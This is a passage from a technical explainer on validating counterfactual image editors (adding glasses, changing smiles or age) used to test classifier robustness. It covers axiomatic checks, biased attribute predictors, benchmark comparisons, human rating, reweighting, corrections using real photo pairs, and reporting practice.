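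The results in the table come from simple digital damage instead of a learned editor, so they don't show how well edited images would do. But the same procedure would work with edits of glasses or lighting, and it requires less of the editor than a robustness score does. The images with the lowest scores must also be the ones most likely to fail in reality, but the predicted drop can be much too large or too small. Even with digital damage, the selection missed a third of the failures on screen and more than half of those in print.

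## How can the editor be checked and the score corrected?

A tester who adds glasses to archive photographs usually has no real photographs of the same people in glasses. The tester can still run some checks on the editor, because a correct edit must have certain properties whatever the true counterfactual looks like. If the editor fails such a check, the score is probably wrong, and it may be wrong even if the editor passes. A tester who knows roughly how the editor fails can sometimes correct the score.

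### Three properties of a correct edit

*Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three checks from axioms that counterfactuals satisfy in every structural causal model. Here, edit(x, a, a′) is the image the editor makes from x, where a lists the old attribute values and a′ the new ones.

Composition means that a null edit returns the original image. Its error is

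d(x, edit(x, a, a))

where d is a distance between images, such as the average difference per pixel. Small errors are easier to see if the tester feeds the result back into the editor several times.

Reversibility means that changing an attribute and then changing it back also returns the original:

d(x, edit(edit(x, a, a′), a′, a))

Effectiveness means that the edited image shows the requested value. If Pₖ is an attribute predictor for attribute k, the error is

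dₖ(Pₖ(edit(x, a, a′)), a′ₖ)

For a yes-or-no attribute such as glasses, testers usually report the predictor's accuracy or F1 score instead.

A correct editor can fail the reversibility check. For example, if an edit adds dark sunglasses, the eyes can't be recovered exactly from the edited face. The check makes sense only where the image determines all the hidden circumstances, and Monteiro and colleagues assume that it does in their experiments.

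An editor can also easily pass the first two checks by doing nothing. Monteiro and colleagues compared trained editors with two deliberately useless ones on handwritten digits with random colours. One returned every image unchanged. The other ignored the original and drew a random image with the requested attributes.

| Editor | Null-edit error | Error after changing the digit and back | Requested digit recognized |
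|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

The editor that changes nothing has perfect composition and reversibility, but it shows the requested digit only when the random request matches the original, about one time in ten. The autoencoder does fairly well on all three checks, but after ten null edits in a row its error grew to 17.36, almost as large as if it had ignored the original from the start.

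Trained editors can leave an image almost unchanged when they are supposed to edit it. Monteiro and colleagues trained a hierarchical autoencoder on CelebA-HQ faces with different weights on the KL term, which penalizes information in the latent code. With a weight of 1, its null-edit error was 1.8 and its round-trip error was 2.5, the lowest of the five weights they tried. But when they used it to change smiles, the attribute predictor's F1 score was only 0.54. With a weight of 10, the F1 score rose to 0.95 and the null-edit error rose to 12.2.

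They found the same trade-off for glasses by varying how many of the editor's 42 layers of codes stayed fixed during the edit:

| Layers kept from the original | Null-edit error | Requested glasses value (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3.7 | 0.854 |
| 8 | 20.9 | 0.932 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 0.979 |

The robustness score depends on how many layers are fixed. With one layer fixed, the editor redraws most of the face, so a smile classifier may react to a different mouth or background. This tends to make the classifier look less robust. With all 42 fixed, the requested change is more often missing, which tends to make the classifier look more robust.

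An editor can get perfect results on all three checks and still be wrong. The earlier editor that reverses people's smiles whenever it changes their age is an example. A null edit changes nothing, so composition is perfect. Changing the age and then changing it back reverses the smile twice, so reversibility is perfect, and the age is always as requested. The axioms describe what counterfactuals share across all causal models, and this editor follows one of those models, which may not be the real one.

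A predictor for smiling would reveal the problem in this case. The tester should therefore run predictors for both the edited attribute and those that ought to stay the same, as Monteiro and colleagues did for digit and colour. This only works for attributes that have labels.

### When the attribute predictor is biased

A predictor trained on biased data can give a biased edit a good score. Suppose most people with glasses in its training photographs wear formal clothes, and the predictor has learned to detect glasses partly from a collar and tie. An editor that adds faint glasses and a tie will then score better than one that adds the same glasses without changing the clothes.

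Monteiro and colleagues tested this with digits whose colour depended on the digit, so many combinations of digit and colour never occurred in training. They trained six autoencoders on this data, resampling it for three of them to weaken the association. They then judged the edits twice, once with predictors trained on unbiased images and once with predictors trained on the biased ones.

Measured with the unbiased predictor, the least effective editor produced the requested digit 94.7% of the time. The same editor came first with the biased predictor, at 57.7%. It also shifted colour the most when it was supposed to change only the digit. The best editor with the unbiased predictor, at 98.9%, came fourth with the biased one. The biased scores had standard deviations of up to 10 points between training runs, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

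Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the bias affected the rankings only slightly. They averaged each editor's rank over four measures of effectiveness, and switching to the biased predictors moved this average by 0.83 places. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a predictor that couldn't distinguish between the six editors would give each of them the middle rank of 3.5, which would also move them by 0.83 places on average.

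The predictors did better when 1% of the training digits had a random colour. Monteiro and colleagues could then resample the images so that digit and colour were independent. Resampling raised the digit predictor's accuracy on unbiased test images from 90.7% to 96.7%, compared with 99.2% for a predictor trained on unbiased data. But it requires a label for the confounding attribute and at least a few examples of every combination. If nobody has labelled the occasion of the photographs, it's safer to train the predictor on a different collection, preferably one where glasses and formal clothes aren't correlated.

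### Results on benchmarks

In their 2024 benchmark, Melistas and colleagues applied such checks to three kinds of editor within causal models. They left out reversibility because some edits can't be undone. They measured null-edit errors with LPIPS, a distance based on the features a neural network extracts from images. They added the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of edited images as a group with those of real ones. Lower values are better for both.

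| Check | Hierarchical autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-edit error, digits | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.049 |
| Null-edit error, faces | 0.063 | 0.295 | 0.290 |
| Null-edit error, brain scans | 0.101 | 0.306 | 0.268 |
| Requested digit recognized | 97.2% | 77.5% | 45.1% |
| Glasses correct after editing glasses (F1) | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.891 |
| Glasses correct after editing the smile (F1) | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.957 |
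| FID, faces with two attributes | 22.0 | 66.4 | 31.6 |
| FID, faces with four attributes | 35.7 | 59.4 | 27.9 |

The hierarchical autoencoder has the best score in most rows, but the lowest for preserving glasses when it edits a smile. That row matters a lot to a tester who wants to change only the smile, although the uncertainties are large enough that the order could be due to chance.

The null-edit error also depends on how distance is measured. In plain pixel differences, the GAN had the smallest error on the faces with two attributes and the hierarchical autoencoder had the largest, but Melistas and colleagues considered pixel differences uninformative for photographs. For a robustness test, the most relevant distance is probably the change in the tested classifier's own score.

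Some of the results may reflect the predictors more than the editors. When each of the three editors changed people's age, the F1 score for baldness was about 0.02. Melistas and colleagues think this is because few people in the training data are bald. A predictor's score on edited images is hard to interpret without its score on real ones.

In their 2025 tests on chest X-rays, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report how far a predictor's performance on edited images differs from its performance on real ones, so exaggerating an attribute also counts as an error. After edits of patients' recorded race, the predictor's AUC for race differed by 0.05 points with their new editor and by 8.6 points with the 2023 hierarchical autoencoder. The new editor did worse on age, where its edits changed the predictor's average error by 0.84 years, compared with 0.45 years for the older editor.

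Where the true counterfactual is available, these checks can be compared with the actual edit error. Wu and colleagues did so for handwritten digits, using random changes in thickness and brightness. These are the errors after a change in thickness for the 2023 hierarchical autoencoder and a simplified version of their own editor:

| Editor | Error in thickness | Error in brightness | Squared error per pixel |
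|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.044 | 0.0220 |
| Simplified version of Wu and colleagues' editor | 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.0067 |

The hierarchical autoencoder comes slightly closer to the correct attribute values, but its squared error is more than three times as large. A tester with only the first two columns would have chosen the editor whose images were further from the true counterfactuals. (The full version of Wu and colleagues' editor had the smallest error in all three columns.)

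### Attributes with a known effect

Goyal and colleagues proposed two diagnostic tests that, unlike the checks so far, involve the classifier. The tests edit attributes whose effect on the classifier is known in advance.

The positive test edits the class itself, which must matter to the classifier. Changing a 3 into an 8 should completely change a good digit classifier's output. On the coloured digits, the measured effect was 0.152, out of a highest possible effect of 0.2. The null test edits a dummy attribute that can't matter. Goyal and colleagues assigned this attribute to each digit at random with a probability of 0.5, trained the editor with it, then changed it and measured an effect of 0.003.

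They count both results as passes, but warn that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct, whereas failing suggests it is substantially wrong. The positive result is about a quarter below the maximum, and they give no threshold for passing. Some of the gap may come from digits the editor changed too weakly. They report the tests only for the coloured digits, where their estimates were already within 7% of the truth. Tests on the coloured bars would have been more informative, because one of the two estimators found only about 10% to 55% of the true effect there when the classifier relied on colour.

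The null test is also easy because a random label isn't correlated with anything in the images, so the editor has nothing to leak. A tester could make it harder by attaching the dummy label to 80% of smiling faces and 20% of the others, then training the editor without a smile label. The dummy label still has no influence on how a photograph looks, so the true counterfactual is the original photograph. If changing the label changes the smile, the classifier's response measures leakage directly. The test shows how easily that type of editor leaks a correlated attribute, though not how much it leaks when it adds glasses.

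### Human raters and other classifiers

Human raters can notice changes to unlabeled attributes. They should see the original and edited images together, without the classifier's output, and answer separately whether the glasses are there, whether the person is still smiling, what else has changed, and whether the edited image looks real. If asked only about realism, they could approve a convincing face that has lost its smile.

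Raters also need to see edits that didn't flip the prediction. If they check only the flips, they can find false flips but not missed ones, so the corrected flip rate can only go down.

The number of images that raters check matters when flip rates are low. If they find no invalid edits in a random sample of 50, the true share could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 images with no invalid edits. Raters may also overlook faint textures that strongly affect a classifier, so a clean result doesn't rule out artefacts.

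A check that takes less work is to run the edited images through an independent classifier, trained on different data, and see whether the flips transfer. A flip that doesn't transfer may come from a peculiarity of the first classifier. One that does may come from a weakness both classifiers share or from an edit that changed the correct answer. In the earlier comparison of classifiers A and B, the 20 faces that lost their smiles flipped both classifiers' predictions, while the 30 faces whose changed background caused a flip flipped only A's. Keeping only the flips that transfer would remove the 30 false ones and keep the other 20, but it would also discard any real failure of A that B doesn't share.

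Transfer is therefore more useful for deciding what raters should look at first than for deciding which flips count. They can check shared flips for lost smiles and unshared ones for odd backgrounds or textures.

### Corrections without new photographs

The simplest correction, described earlier, is to compare the edited image with its null edit instead of the original. This removes reconstruction error from the sensitivity, but not the errors that arise only when the attribute changes.

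If raters find invalid edits, the tester can relabel or remove them. When an edit meant to add glasses also removes a smile, relabelling the face as "not smiling" makes the accuracy on that image meaningful again. But it doesn't correct the flip rate, which uses no labels, or show how the classifier would have reacted to the same smile with glasses.

Removing invalid edits changes which people are in the test. Suppose raters remove 80 of 1,000 edits, and the classifier flips on 46 of the remaining 920, or 5%. With correct edits for all 1,000 people, the rate could be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of the 80 caused a flip, to 12.6%, if all of them did. The top of that range is extreme, but an editor may well fail on faces turned to the side, and the classifier may also do poorly on them. The tester can check whether the people removed differ from those kept by comparing their original photographs.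 The tester should set the removal rule before seeing the classifier's predictions and apply it to all edits.

The tester can also repeat the test with several editors. If three editors give flip rates of 4%, 7% and 9%, the tester can report "4% to 9%" instead of picking one. This range is not a confidence interval, and the true rate can lie outside it. A narrow range may only mean that the editors share an error. It helps to choose editors with different designs and training data, and to report every result, including inconvenient ones.

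The tester can also give more weight to edited images that look real. To do this, they train a network to distinguish edited faces with glasses from an equal number of real ones. If D(x) is the estimated probability that image x is real, the weight is

w(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

The failure rate can be corrected by weighting each edited image by an estimate of how common such images are among real photographs relative to edited ones. Suppose 10% of the edited faces are blurred but only 1% of the real ones are, and the classifier fails on half of the blurred faces and 5% of the sharp ones. The unweighted failure rate is 9.5%. Weighting blurred faces by 0.1 and sharp ones by 1.1 lowers it to about 5.5%, which is the rate for the real mix of blurred and sharp faces.

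Reweighting can also bring confounding back into a correct test. In the invented collection, 75% of the real photographs with glasses are formal portraits, but after a correct edit that gives everyone glasses, only 35% of the edited photographs are. The network would learn that portraits are more common among the real photographs with glasses than among the edited ones, and the weights would lower the average smile score from the correct 0.66 to 0.5. The tester can avoid this by training separate networks for portraits and snapshots, if the photographs are labeled that way. Reweighting also can't make up for images the editor never produces, such as faces with dark sunglasses.

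### Using photographs that already show glasses

Some real photographs in the collection already show people with glasses, and the tester can use them to correct the average. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the average outcome of a treatment that combines generated outcomes with observed ones. Applied to classifier scores, it becomes

corrected average = mean(s) + mean[(A / π) · (f(x) − s)]

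Here s is the photograph's score after the editor has set the attribute to "glasses", and A is 1 if the original already shows glasses and 0 if it doesn't. For photographs with glasses, f(x) − s is the difference in score between the real image and its null edit. π is the probability of wearing glasses given the labelled circumstances, and it compensates for how rarely some kinds of photograph include glasses. In the invented collection, π is 150/350 for portraits and 50/650 for snapshots.

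Suppose the editor draws all glasses in a way that lowers the smile score by 0.05, so the mean of s is 0.61 instead of 0.66. The second term adds back 0.05, and the corrected average is 0.66.

Suppose the editor copies photographs perfectly when nothing changes, and lowers the score by 0.05 only when it adds glasses to the 800 people without them. The mean of s is then 0.62. The null edits are perfect, so the second term is zero and the error remains. The correction works only if the editor makes the same mistakes on faces that already have glasses as on faces that don't, which is doubtful for editors trained to return exact copies. The correction also doesn't remove hidden confounding, because the tester calculates π from the labels.

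### Using a few real pairs

A small set of real pairs gives a more direct correction. The tester photographs some volunteers with and without glasses, runs the editor on the pictures without, and compares the classifier's reaction to the edited and the real glasses. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference, because a large set of cheap predictions supplements a small set of real measurements:

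corrected score = mean on the edits + mean of (real − edited) on the pairs

In an invented example, the classifier's prediction flips on 9% of 5,000 edited faces. On 200 real pairs, it flips on 9.5% of the edited images and 5.5% of the real ones. The corrected flip rate is

9% + (5.5% − 9.5%) = 5%

The uncertainty depends on how often the edited and real images disagree. The 200 pairs might look like this:

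| | Flip with real glasses | No flip with real glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip with edited glasses | 6 | 13 |
| No flip with edited glasses | 5 | 176 |

Each pair contributes a difference of −1 for a false flip, +1 for a missed flip and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.3, so the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.3² / 200 + 0.09 · 0.91 / 5,000) ≈ 0.022

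and the 95% interval is about 4 points either way, from roughly 1% to 9%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. Editing another 5,000 faces would barely narrow the interval, while 800 pairs would reduce it to about 2 points either way.

The real pairs alone would have given a more precise estimate here, because the edited images agree too poorly with the real ones to add useful information. The flip rate in the real pairs is 5.5%, with an interval of about 3.2 points either way. If the 200 pairs had contained 8 false flips and no missed ones, the corrected rate would still be 5%, but with an interval of 2.8 points either way.

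The tester can avoid this loss by giving the edits less weight:

corrected score = real mean on the pairs + λ · (mean on all edits − edited mean on the pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the real photographs. For the pairs in the table, the best λ is about 0.28, which gives a corrected flip rate of 5.4%, with an interval of about 2.9 points either way.

Unlike the other corrections, this one doesn't require the tester to know what the editor gets wrong, because the measured difference includes the effects of faint frames, leakage and artefacts. But the volunteers have to be a random sample of the people in the test, or at least similar to them. If they are all young adults photographed in a laboratory, the correction may be wrong for older people in snapshots.

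The real pairs aren't perfect counterfactuals either, because expressions change between shots. Photographing each volunteer twice without glasses would show how often such changes alone flip the prediction. Comparable real pairs don't exist for attributes such as age.

### What to disclose

Someone reading the result of such a test can't judge it from a flip rate alone. A report should include at least the following:

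- The exact question, including which other attributes the edit was meant to change and which it was meant to hold fixed.
- The editor's training data and labels, any overlap with the classifier's training data, and the guidance weight or other setting for the strength of the edit.
- Whether the score compares the edit with the original or with the null edit, and how often the null edit alone flips the prediction.
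- Flips in each direction, the sensitivity and the classifier's threshold. For a worst-case search, also the number of attempts per image.
- The results of the checks on the test images themselves, with each attribute predictor's accuracy on real images and a description of its training data.
- How many edits people judged, how many were invalid, and the score before and after removing them.
- The results for every editor tried.
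- For a correction with real pairs, the number of pairs, how the tester chose the volunteers, and the uncorrected score next to the corrected one with its interval.

Example images should be a random sample of the edits, since almost any editor can produce a few convincing ones. If privacy rules allow it, the tester should also publish all the edited images with the classifier's scores, so that others can rate the images again or run another classifier on them.
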